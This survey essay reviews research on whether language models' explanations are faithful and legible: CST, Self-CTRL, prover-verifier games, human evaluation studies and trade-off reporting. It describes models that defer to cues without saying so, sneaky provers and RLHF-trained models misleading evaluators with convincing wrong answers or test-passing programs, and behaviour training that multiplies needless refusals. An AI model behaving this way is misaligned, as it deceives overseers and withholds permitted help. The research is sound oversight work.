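Asking about a different input makes leakage much less of a problem. A predictor may still rely on general knowledge instead of the explanation, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out, so it guesses both with and without the explanation, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

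normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 30% of the predictor's errors, so the normalised gain is 0.30.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, most of them based on real records of patients, employees or bank customers. With the models' explanations, five predictors, all of them language models, made 11% to 37% fewer errors, which raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

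Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts train models to do better. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), has five steps, and the last four repeat for up to six rounds:

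1. The researchers make pairs of related questions. In one version, the first question contains a cue, such as someone's opinion about the answer, and the second is the same question without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes the second question, for example by asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely.
2. The model answers both questions, without seeing one while it answers the other.
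3. A predictor reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and guesses the model's answer to the second. The reasoning counts as faithful if the guess is right. For comparison, the predictor also guesses without the reasoning.
4. If the guess based on the reasoning is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, keeping the same answer. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the predictor guesses right.
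5. The model trains towards the successful reasoning and away from the failed reasoning.

The loss in the last step is

loss = −R × log P(good reasoning) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − P(bad reasoning))

where P is the probability that the model writes that reasoning and the answer that follows it. The first term falls as the good version becomes more likely, and the second falls as the bad version becomes less likely. The weight R rises to 5 when the reasoning made the difference to the predictor, either by correcting a wrong guess or by spoiling a right one.

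In one published example, a man who can't pay for dinner sets fire to waste paper in the men's room as a diversion and chars the ceiling. He is guilty of arson under both answer options, under A because he started the fire to commit an unlawful act and under B because he was reckless about the damage. Without a cue, the large open model Qwen3-235B answers A. The model answers B when the question begins with a statement that Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky thinks the answer is B.

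Before training, the model wrote in its reasoning that Sapolsky works in neuroscience and that this was a legal question, then argued for B on legal grounds. Predictors would expect it to answer B without the cue too, whether they read the reasoning or saw only the answer. After training, the model argues for A, writes that it would answer A, and then says it will defer to Sapolsky. Only a predictor who reads this reasoning can tell that the model would have answered A without him, so the example would receive the higher weight in training.

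CST doesn't discourage the model from deferring. In this example, the model defers to a neuroscientist and abandons an answer that Hase and Potts consider correct. It still earns the reward because it admits that it deferred.

### Large gains on cues and small ones elsewhere

The abstract reports a 35-point gain in monitor accuracy with cues, but the experiments measure the gain in g-mean. For gpt-oss-120b, the g-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, and by 35 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Before training, the predictor caught only 12% of the answers to the logic questions that a cue had swayed; afterwards it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Qwen3-235B gained about 36 points on MMLU from training, but only 11 from a prompt that described the test to it.

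The predictor that saw only the answer did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The improvement also extended to kinds of cue the models hadn't trained on, such as an answer from a Ouija board. The predictors were large models, so the experiments don't show how much of the reasoning a weak predictor could follow, though almost any reader should find it easy to use an open admission that a cue influenced the answer.

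On general counterfactuals, the predictor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, it rose because the model's answers had become more consistent, which helped the predictor even without the reasoning. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other. There was no gain on MMLU.

One reason may be that the model can't know which question comes next. In another experiment, the researchers put the cue in the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The model learned to bring up a cue unprompted, but it had to guess which one. If it discussed a comment marking the right answer and the second question contained a professor's opinion, its reasoning didn't help the predictor. General counterfactuals can differ from the original question in many more ways than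 the cue they contain.

CST also failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Training Qwen3-235B on cues in favour of an answer raised its g-mean from 34% to 72%. Training on cues against an answer raised the g-mean only from 53% to 57%, even though the researchers tested the model on the same four cues they had trained it on. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but still rarely reported such cues correctly on new questions. Every question had two options, so a cue against one was in effect a cue for the other. Hase and Potts suspect that the wording is the problem, since language models often handle negation badly.

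### The benefit of rewriting

Rewriting made the training about five times faster. gpt-oss-120b reached a g-mean of 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning can reward an admission only if the model happens to write one, whereas a rewriter can add one almost every time. If 80% of the reasoning is already faithful and rewriting fixes 90% of the rest, the model has a good example to learn from on 98% of the questions.

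Rewriting also did better on new kinds of cue, with a g-mean of 81% against 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed its length. On general counterfactuals, where rewriting succeeded less often, the researchers combined the two methods by sampling 16 attempts at each question.

An earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses rewriting. When reasoning relied on a cue but didn't mention it, a language model edits the reasoning to mention the cue, and the trained model learns to imitate the edited version. When Hase and Potts ran both methods on gpt-oss-120b, verbalisation fine-tuning raised the g-mean by 5 points and CST raised it by 27. CST caught more of the swayed answers and produced fewer false alarms, probably because it also trains on cases where the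 cue had no effect, so the model learns when an admission would be false. Hase and Potts invented CST, so they may have set it up more carefully than the other method.

### What happened to accuracy

In the main text of their paper, Hase and Potts describe task accuracy as largely unaffected, typically within 1 to 2 points. In the limitations section, they say more directly that there is a small loss, usually of 1 to 2 points. They attribute the loss to leaving correctness out of the training, and suspect that adding a reward for right answers would easily reduce it.

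An appendix reports a better result for gpt-oss-120b, which was trained on one set of science questions and tested on 1,000 others of a kind where reasoning helps a lot. After training, its accuracy was 90.1%, down from 90.2% (a difference of one question), and its g-mean on cues had risen from 0.61 to 0.84.

These figures compare a trained model with itself before training, rather than with a model trained only for correctness, so the true legibility tax could be larger. Still, there is good reason to expect a small tax, because the reward never requires the model to change an answer, and the training data include many of the model's own answers to questions without cues, which helps keep those answers stable.

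The training can change behaviour by accident, though. A high R gives extra weight to examples where a cue swayed the model, and from these the model learns to follow cues as well as to admit following them. Hase and Potts set R to 5 because this kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and they warn that higher values can increase it. Most of the cues pointed to wrong answers, so a model that followed cues more often would make more mistakes when they were present, and an accuracy test without cues would not detect this.

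### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

When a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, training can change either one. Self-CTRL, the method developed by Pres and colleagues, allows both. Explanation training changes the explanation to fit the behaviour, and behaviour training does the reverse.

The model produces its description and its behaviour in separate conversations, so it can't copy one from the other. In explanation training, it writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that best match a fixed sample of its behaviour. Behaviour training holds the description fixed and favours whichever of several responses best match it. A mixed version does both at once.

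The cleanest test uses imaginary coins. Pres and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write out sequences of 100 flips for each of 100 named coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 10% to 90%. For half the coins, they also taught it to state the chance of heads. For the other half, it learned to imitate the flips but couldn't say how biased the coin was. Explanation training on 40 of those coins then scored each stated chance p by how well it fitted the model's own flips:

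score = (h × log p + t × log(1 − p)) / (h + t)

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. With 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The model therefore earns most by stating the actual frequency, and nobody has to tell it what that is.

Pres and colleagues measured the results with R², which is 1 if every stated chance is exactly right and 0 if the errors are as large as if the model had stated the average chance for every coin. On ten coins that explanation training never used, R² against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true chances for all the other coins scored 0.62. The test was small, but the model seems to have learned to report something about itself that it wasn't taught to report. Its reports are still rough, since an R² of 0.64 on these coins implies a typical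 error of about 15 percentage points. The model might give a chance of 55% or 85% for a coin that it makes land heads 70% of the time.

### Predicting refusals

The second test uses requests that the model might refuse. Pres and colleagues sorted requests into ten categories, such as privacy and hate speech. They asked Llama to describe in two or three sentences what it would and wouldn't write in each category, and separately gave it the requests. No formula can score how well a response matches a written description, so eight copies of the same model, with prompts based on different moral outlooks, judged whether each response was consistent with the description.

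After training, an auditor (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) read each rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or answer if the rule was accurate. The second column shows how often the model refused when the auditor expected it to. The normalised gain comes from a separate test, in which the auditor predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests with and without seeing the rule.

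| Training | Expected refusals that occurred | Normalised gain | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 1% |
| Explanation | 92% | 0.81 | 3% |
| Mixed | 91% | 0.66 | 7% |
| Behaviour | 62% | −0.29 | 10% |

Explanation training raised the figure from 36% to 92%, but that rise probably overstates the improvement. The trained rules tend to be about extreme harms, such as instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, so the auditor wrote requests that almost any model would refuse. The normalised gain is better evidence because it uses the same 400 requests for every version. By that measure, the rules were slightly misleading before training, and afterwards they removed about four-fifths of the auditor's errors.

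Behaviour training improved safety more than mixed training did. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it reduced the share that succeeded from 15.0% to 0.5%, compared with 3.5% after mixed training.

### What each direction costs

Explanation training left the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. The auditor's accuracy without the rule stayed at 73%, and a penalty for drift helped keep the responses from changing. Attacks on HarmBench succeeded somewhat less often, however, so the responses did change a little.

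The main drawback is that a rule can become accurate by ruling out less. For example, someone with a set of university applications asked the model to highlight candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with the programme's traditional values. Before explanation training, the model's rule excluded content that promotes discrimination, but the model offered to help anyway. After training, it still offered to help, and its rule now excluded things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. This is more honest because the rule no longer contradicts the behaviour. But the quoted rule doesn't mention discrimination, so a reader has to infer from the omission that the model will assist.

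The jury didn't prevent this. In another example, the model's rule for requests about human control over AI was that it wouldn't explain how to hack credit card systems. The jurors had instructions to reject any rule irrelevant to the request, but all eight approved this one for a request to give an AI assistant final authority over a company's projects.

Behaviour training made the model less helpful. Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 3 in 300 to 30 in 300, which the abstract describes as no substantial increase. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original 62% in every version, but a test with 200 questions could miss a loss of several points. Measuring the legibility tax only by wrong answers on such a test would leave out the needless refusals.

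The extra caution also made the model easier to predict without reading its rules, raising the auditor's accuracy in that condition from 73.0% to 78.5%. The normalised gain of −0.29 implies that the auditor was only about 72% accurate with the rule, so it would have done better to ignore it. Pres and colleagues explain that the untrained rules were vague, and a model trained to satisfy a vague rule moves towards a generic, well-behaved default that anyone could anticipate.

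At the extreme, a model could say that it refuses everything and then refuse everything. Pres and colleagues had to guard against this by adding a judge that penalised needless refusals and by continuing to train the model on ordinary instructions. They also warn that Self-CTRL may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

Explanation training needs varied behaviour to learn from. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model complied with almost every request in the training data, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one. The trained rules did little to help the auditor.

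### Does a good prediction reveal the cause?

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing what produces it. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode, but its explanation is low income. If poorer people mostly live in poorer areas, the explanation will predict most of the model's decisions. It will make wrong predictions for well-paid applicants from poor areas, but nobody will notice unless they test such cases.

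*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities of an explanation. Mayne and colleagues instead use simulatability to measure faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. That seems right, but the loan example shows that an explanation can help an observer predict the model without being faithful.

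There is evidence that explanations draw on some self-knowledge. A model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behavior than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. But this result is an average over many explanations, so it can't establish that any particular one is true. Taking the test questions from real records may also hide false explanations, because facts that usually go together in life will usually go together in the test.

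Some researchers look for causes more directly, by interfering with the model. They may insert a mistake into its written reasoning, or make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step, and then check whether its answer changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models on one such measure at a time to see whether the others improved too. Training on one measure that alters the text improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second, when about half would improve by chance. Training on the unlearning measure improved the text-based scores more often, in 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 cases.

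Sun and colleagues didn't train for simulatability, so CST and Self-CTRL might still do well on these tests. But if training on one measure of faithfulness often fails to improve a closely related one, a gain in simulatability is only weak evidence of a gain on other measures.

It is also unclear whether explanations from a model trained with CST describe how it reaches its answers. Under the rewriting instructions, an explanation should argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, then say that the cue changed its mind. The trained model's reasoning about the arson case follows this script closely. The model may now work out its own answer and then defer to the cue, in which case training has made the explanation true by changing how the model decides. Or it may have learned to recognise the cues that usually sway it and recite the script, while the cue affects the answer just as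 it did before. A predictor would do equally well in both cases. Deleting the sentence about Sapolsky and checking whether the model goes back to answer A would help to tell them apart, but Hase and Potts report no such test.

The model's low rate of false alarms shows that it doesn't report cues indiscriminately. However, Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on cues and training on general counterfactuals, which suggests that the model learned to report cues without getting better at describing its reasoning in general. That may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a professor's opinion swayed an answer, but the real cause matters much more to someone who has to predict the model in a situation that training didn't cover. Pres and colleagues didn't test their rules on adversarial requests, and they expect Self-CTRL to miss rare behaviours because it learns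 only from what the model does during training.

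## Do the gains reach human readers?

Most of these methods reward success by a weaker model, in the hope that people will benefit too. A model is a convenient substitute because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, but it doesn't make the same mistakes as a person. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the verifier gave a high score to a solution from late in training that few adults would accept, since it stated that November has 11 days and calculated 70 ÷ 75 as 16.67. Researchers therefore need to test human readers to find out whether legibility training helps them.

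### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested this with 75 contractors, who judged whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct. The solutions came from the starting model, from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of training for correctness alone, and from the helpful prover after each round of checkability training. The researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each version, so a contractor who accepted everything would be right about half the time.

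The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers told them that they might not have time to read everything. One sample task gives the weights of several animals and asks for their total weight in a container. The solution includes the statement "the pink frog is a green toad" and rewrites the final sum several times before reaching the correct answer, 260 pounds. The researchers capped each person's work at four hours to limit learning and fatigue, and excluded four people who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements.

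The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems that model often got wrong. They made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary of the paper. When the model was trained for checkability instead, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover solved far more problems.

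Checkability training therefore preserved legibility but didn't raise it. The contractors improved over the rounds but only matched the starting level at the end, so the solutions from early rounds must have been harder to judge than the starting model's. Stopping after one round would have left the solutions less legible to people than before training.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the contractors didn't judge the same problems for every version. The researchers left out problems on which a version's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which removed about a third of them in each round. A more accurate model also makes its mistakes on different and probably harder problems. This may have exaggerated the harm from correctness-only training, because that training produced the most accurate model.

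The contractors also had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, while the researchers classified solutions as correct or incorrect by the final answer. A careful contractor who rejected a solution because of a faulty step would apparently be marked wrong if its final answer was right. Long, messy solutions probably contain more faulty steps.

### Solutions written to mislead

The wrong solutions in the main study were ordinary mistakes. Only an earlier pilot tested people on the sneaky prover's solutions, with 10 contractors and a one-minute time limit. The contractors labelled a fairly high share correctly, but that share fell over the rounds.

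Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue or boredom could explain the fall, or improvement with practice could have hidden how much harder the solutions became to judge. A real fall is plausible, since GPT-4's ratings of short passages suggest that later sneaky solutions still had a clear flaw but were sounder elsewhere.

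Kirchner and colleagues treat this as evidence of transfer from small models to people, because deceptive solutions that are harder for the verifier to catch are also harder for people to catch. But the verifier, unlike human readers, is trained on each round's deceptive solutions before it scores the next round's.

The pilot also tested a simpler game, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. A test with ten people could easily miss a modest improvement, but the result is still a reason not to treat a verifier that is harder to fool as proof that the solutions are clearer.

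### People predicting a model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* reports a human test of simulatability with older kinds of explanation. The researchers recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One set of models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted a model's outputs, then saw explanations and predicted the same outputs again, so any improvement should be due to the explanations.

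Without explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. LIME raised their accuracy on income by 11 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20. A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. The other three methods showed no clear benefit. Even the two positive results are weak evidence, because *Evaluating Explainable AI* reports 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one would be statistically significant by chance if the explanations had no effect.

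In one case, a model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and one method attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The explanation didn't help the students predict the model's rating after "teary" replaced that word. Only 7 of their 13 predictions were right.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. A combination of several methods got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people whether an explanation is good may therefore reveal little about whether it helps them.

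*Do Models Explain Themselves?* found the same for explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. How plausible people found an explanation correlated at only 0.012 with how well it predicted the model's other answers. Disagreement between raters can't account for this, because their plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. For example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. That sounds sensible, but GPT-4 also said that pork belly was not hard to find there.

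### Can a model stand in for the reader?

The same paper tested whether language models draw the same conclusions from an explanation as people. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying exam read an explanation and inferred how the model would answer related questions. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Two people | Person and GPT-3 | Person and GPT-4 |
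|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no factual questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Picking the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, which is good evidence that a capable model can replace a person in this test. GPT-3 was a much worse substitute. This matters for methods that use a weak model as the predictor, because a model weak enough to make training difficult may also be too weak to read as a person does.

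The human standard is also low. A kappa of 0.265 means that two people who each say yes half the time agree in 63% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To make the task less subjective, the researchers told workers to infer only what the explanation logically implied, with some common sense. GPT-4 therefore resembles a trained reader following a rule more than an ordinary user, who might skim the explanation and guess.

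### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) roughly amounts to rewarding a model for readers' approval, using a reward model that imitates human judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One reward model was trained on general preferences between chatbot replies, and another on people's judgements of arguments on this task. They rewarded a second model, which wrote programs, for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate human evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

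The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes each. They used 250 questions for each task. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
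| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they weren't trying less hard.

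The programs also became less readable. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, it cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimate that this left the model without the information to answer between 86% and 88% of the questions. The reward model was given none of the passage. Because neither model had the information to identify the right answers, the trained model could earn more reward only by making its answers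 sound right.

The researchers reran the question task with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

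The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model wasn't given the passage because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. Their objection seems fair, since the paper presents its training as standard practice.

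The replication covered only one of the three settings. It shows that ordinary RLHF need not have this effect, but because it didn't repeat the human study, it doesn't show how often people would accept the answers that were still wrong. The programming result is less affected, though the code for that experiment cut some problem descriptions short and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense ones.

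Wen and colleagues' human results still show what can happen when the judge that sets the reward can't check the answer. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by using known answers in the prover's reward. A developer who rewards approval on questions without known answers doesn't have that protection. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar problem with RLHF in a different setting. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose above 80%, but unverified claims, empty rhetoric and other misleading language also became more common. That study measured the wording of responses, which is weaker evidence than people's mistakes.

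### Automatic ratings of legibility

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model rate chains of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the reasoning is in the language of the question and the person who asked it could follow it. Coverage is whether the chain contains all the steps that person would need to reach the answer. They rate only chains that lead to correct answers on hard questions, because a model may not need written reasoning for easy ones, and a failed attempt may be hard to follow because the reasoning itself was muddled.

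The researchers first checked the ratings on versions of one chemistry solution that they had damaged by hand, either by making the language more flowery and nonsensical or by deleting steps. They revised the rater's instructions until its scores matched their expectations, so this check was partly a way of building the rater. They then damaged many real reasoning chains automatically, for example by encoding the text or removing an important step. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 50% when the damage affected the language, and coverage scores fell when steps were missing. These checks show that the rater detects deliberate damage, but they don't measure how well people understood the text.

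The five models tested scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, yet it ranked 11th of 12 when Roytburg and colleagues tested how well weaker models could continue its reasoning. One possible reason is that a capable rater unconsciously fills in small gaps where a beginner might get stuck.

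A high score is good evidence that a chain isn't gibberish and has no obvious gaps, but not much evidence that a person could find a mistake in it. Every rated chain leads to a correct answer, and the legibility scale doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer could score 4. Length doesn't lower the ratings either, so a chain that takes an hour to read can get the top score. Emmons and colleagues intend the scores as an easy early warning that reasoning is becoming harder to follow, and the ratings are much better suited to that than to predicting what a reader would understand.

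### A study that would settle the matter

Kim and Lee didn't test their translator on human readers. The gains from tandem training, the transfer reward, Counterfactual Simulation Training and Self-CTRL were all for models. None of these results shows directly that a person would do better.

A useful experiment would recruit people without special training and give them problems that they could check but not quickly solve, such as whether a tax calculation follows the rules. School arithmetic is too easy for this, because a reader can ignore the solution and redo the sum. The researchers would assign readers at random to four groups:

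1. The first sees only the answer.
2. The second also sees a solution from the starting model.
3. The third sees a solution from a model trained only for correctness.
4. The fourth sees a solution from a model trained for legibility.

All four groups would judge the same answers to the same problems, so difficulty would not differ between versions as it did in Kirchner and colleagues' study. Half the answers would be wrong, some of them written by a model trained to make wrong answers convincing. Readers could take as long as they would in ordinary use, and the researchers would record the time. For factual questions, a fifth group could see the evidence without an explanation. Sun's thesis includes a user study on the roles of evidence and explanations in checking a model's verdicts.

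The researchers should report separately how often readers accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of wrong answers that readers reject, they would need about 1,470 judgements of wrong answers per group. If each reader judged 10 right and 10 wrong answers, the four main groups would need about 600 people in total, and somewhat more because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. The total of about 12,000 judgements is fewer than Kirchner and colleagues collected.

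The comparison with the first group, which saw only the answer, matters most. If readers did better with legible solutions than with solutions from the correctness-only model, but no better than with the answer alone, the training would have removed a source of confusion without helping anyone check the answer.

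## How should the trade-off between legibility and accuracy be reported?

Researchers usually report the accuracy lost to legibility training as one number, the gap between a model trained to be legible and a model trained only to be accurate. That gap can look large or small depending on the scale, and it describes only one pair of models. A better report would give enough accuracy figures for readers to calculate the loss on the scale they care about, and would plot accuracy against legibility for many versions of the model.

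### One loss on several scales

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model for checkability, it reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% when they trained for correctness alone. Accuracy was therefore 20 percentage points, or a quarter, lower. The error rate doubled from 20% to 40%, which matters most to someone who has to find and fix each mistake. Since the model started at roughly 40% accuracy, training for checkability produced about half the gain of training for correctness alone. The table gives the same calculations for two other comparisons.

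| Comparison | Accuracy | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Errors multiply by | Share of gain or lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 80% → 60% | 20 | 25% | 2.0 | about 50% |
| Kim and Lee, ordinary game | 57.0% → 22.3% | 34.7 | 61% | 1.8 | 73% |
| West and colleagues, tandem training | 39% → 33% | 6 | 15% | 1.1 | 40% |

In the first two rows, the last column compares the accuracy loss with what correctness-only training had gained over the starting model. There was no such gain for tandem training, because reinforcement learning without a partner also lowered accuracy, so the 40% is a share of the senior model's 15-point lead over the junior. If the senior lost that entire lead, a user could run the junior instead and get the same accuracy.

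Kim and Lee's loss of accuracy is the largest on every scale except the factor by which errors increased. Kirchner and colleagues' loss is larger on that scale because Kim and Lee's solver already got 43% of the problems wrong. The tandem result looks mild in every column except the last.

That column is also the least reliable, because dividing by a small lead magnifies every measurement error. The tandem test set had 1,319 problems. Treating the three accuracies as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points for the 6-point loss, and about 20% to 60% for the 40%.

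No single scale suits every reader, so the simplest solution is to report four accuracies: those of the starting model, the model trained only for correctness, the legible model and the predictor. Readers can then calculate the ratios they need.

### How precise are the figures?

For an accuracy of 57% on Kim and Lee's 1,024 test problems, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 1,024) ≈ 0.03

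or about 3 points either way. Nobody could tell 57.0% from 56.9% with a test of this size if the two systems had worked independently.

The translator saw the solver's answers and changed only about two of them, so comparing the two models problem by problem is much more precise than treating their scores as independent. A fresh test set would be unlikely to show a gap of even one point. Researchers who test two models on the same problems should report this paired comparison, which requires no extra testing.

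Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed could produce a solver at 54% or a prover at 30%. Measuring that variation requires repeated training runs, however many test problems are used.

### Drawing the curve

The strength of the penalty can change the result completely. *ExpThink* (2026) shows this clearly, although it penalized length, not illegibility. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and varied the reward for answers that were correct but too long. With a reward of zero, the harshest setting, the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong, and it scored 43.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With a reward of 0.5, it scored 82.2%, so testing only the harshest setting would have made shortening answers seem far more harmful to accuracy than it has to be. Raising the reward to 0.7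 added between 2 and 7 points on most tests but made answers more than 50% longer.

A fair plot of the trade-off needs several values of the penalty weight, including zero, with several runs at each. Every run appears as a point, with one interval for accuracy and another for legibility. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto frontier. It helps to mark the frontier but keep the dominated points visible, because they show how easily the method fails.

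Selecting the models with the best measured trade-offs between legibility and accuracy favors those that scored well by luck. If ten training runs are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the one that appears to be on the frontier will probably do worse on new problems. Researchers should use one set of problems to choose the models on the frontier and a different set to measure those models again.

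The weights have to vary enough to affect the results. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B for accuracy, conciseness and clarity at three fixed weightings. In one set of runs, they cut the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.334 and then to 0.25. The average accuracy of the undominated versions was 83.2%, 83.2% and 83.7%, and clarity was 96.2%, 93.5% and 97.0%. Their clarity score came from simple rules that the model nearly always satisfied, so the goals may hardly have conflicted. The three points are too close together to trace a trade-off curve, and they can't show whether the model could become clearer in a real sense without losing accuracy or the rules were too easy.

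Even a wide range of weights can miss good models. A weighted sum never selects a point on the frontier that lies below the straight line between two others, like policy D among the four discussed earlier. A gap in the curve may therefore mean either that no model exists there or that a weighted sum can't select it. Setting a minimum level of legibility or plotting versions saved partway through training can fill such gaps.

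### Hypervolume

Two frontiers are hard to compare by eye when they cross. Hypervolume reduces each frontier to one number. With two measures, this number is the area of the region that the frontier's points dominate, bounded by a reference point that is worse than all of them.

When methods are compared by the area their models cover on a plot of accuracy against predictor success, the choice of reference point can change which method looks better. Suppose one method produces a single model with 70% accuracy and 70% predictor success. Another produces two models, one with 80% accuracy and 50% predictor success, the other with 50% accuracy and 80% predictor success. With the reference point at zero on both axes, the single model covers an area of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the pair covers 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so the second method looks better. With the reference point at 45% on both axes,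 the single model covers 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and the pair covers 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0325, so the first method looks better.

*Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) explains that a distant reference point generally favours extreme solutions, while a close one gives more weight to the middle. One rule it considers sets the reference point 10% below the worst value of each measure on the frontier, which is how 50% becomes 45% in the example. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) reviewed how software researchers make such comparisons. Some used the worst value from any run, some used the limits of the problem, and some used the worst values on the frontier itself. The last choice can give the most extreme solutions no weight.

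A natural reference point for accuracy is the predictor's own accuracy, because a model less accurate than its predictor has little use. For legibility, the reference point can be the score the predictor would get by guessing. Researchers should fix both before they see any results.

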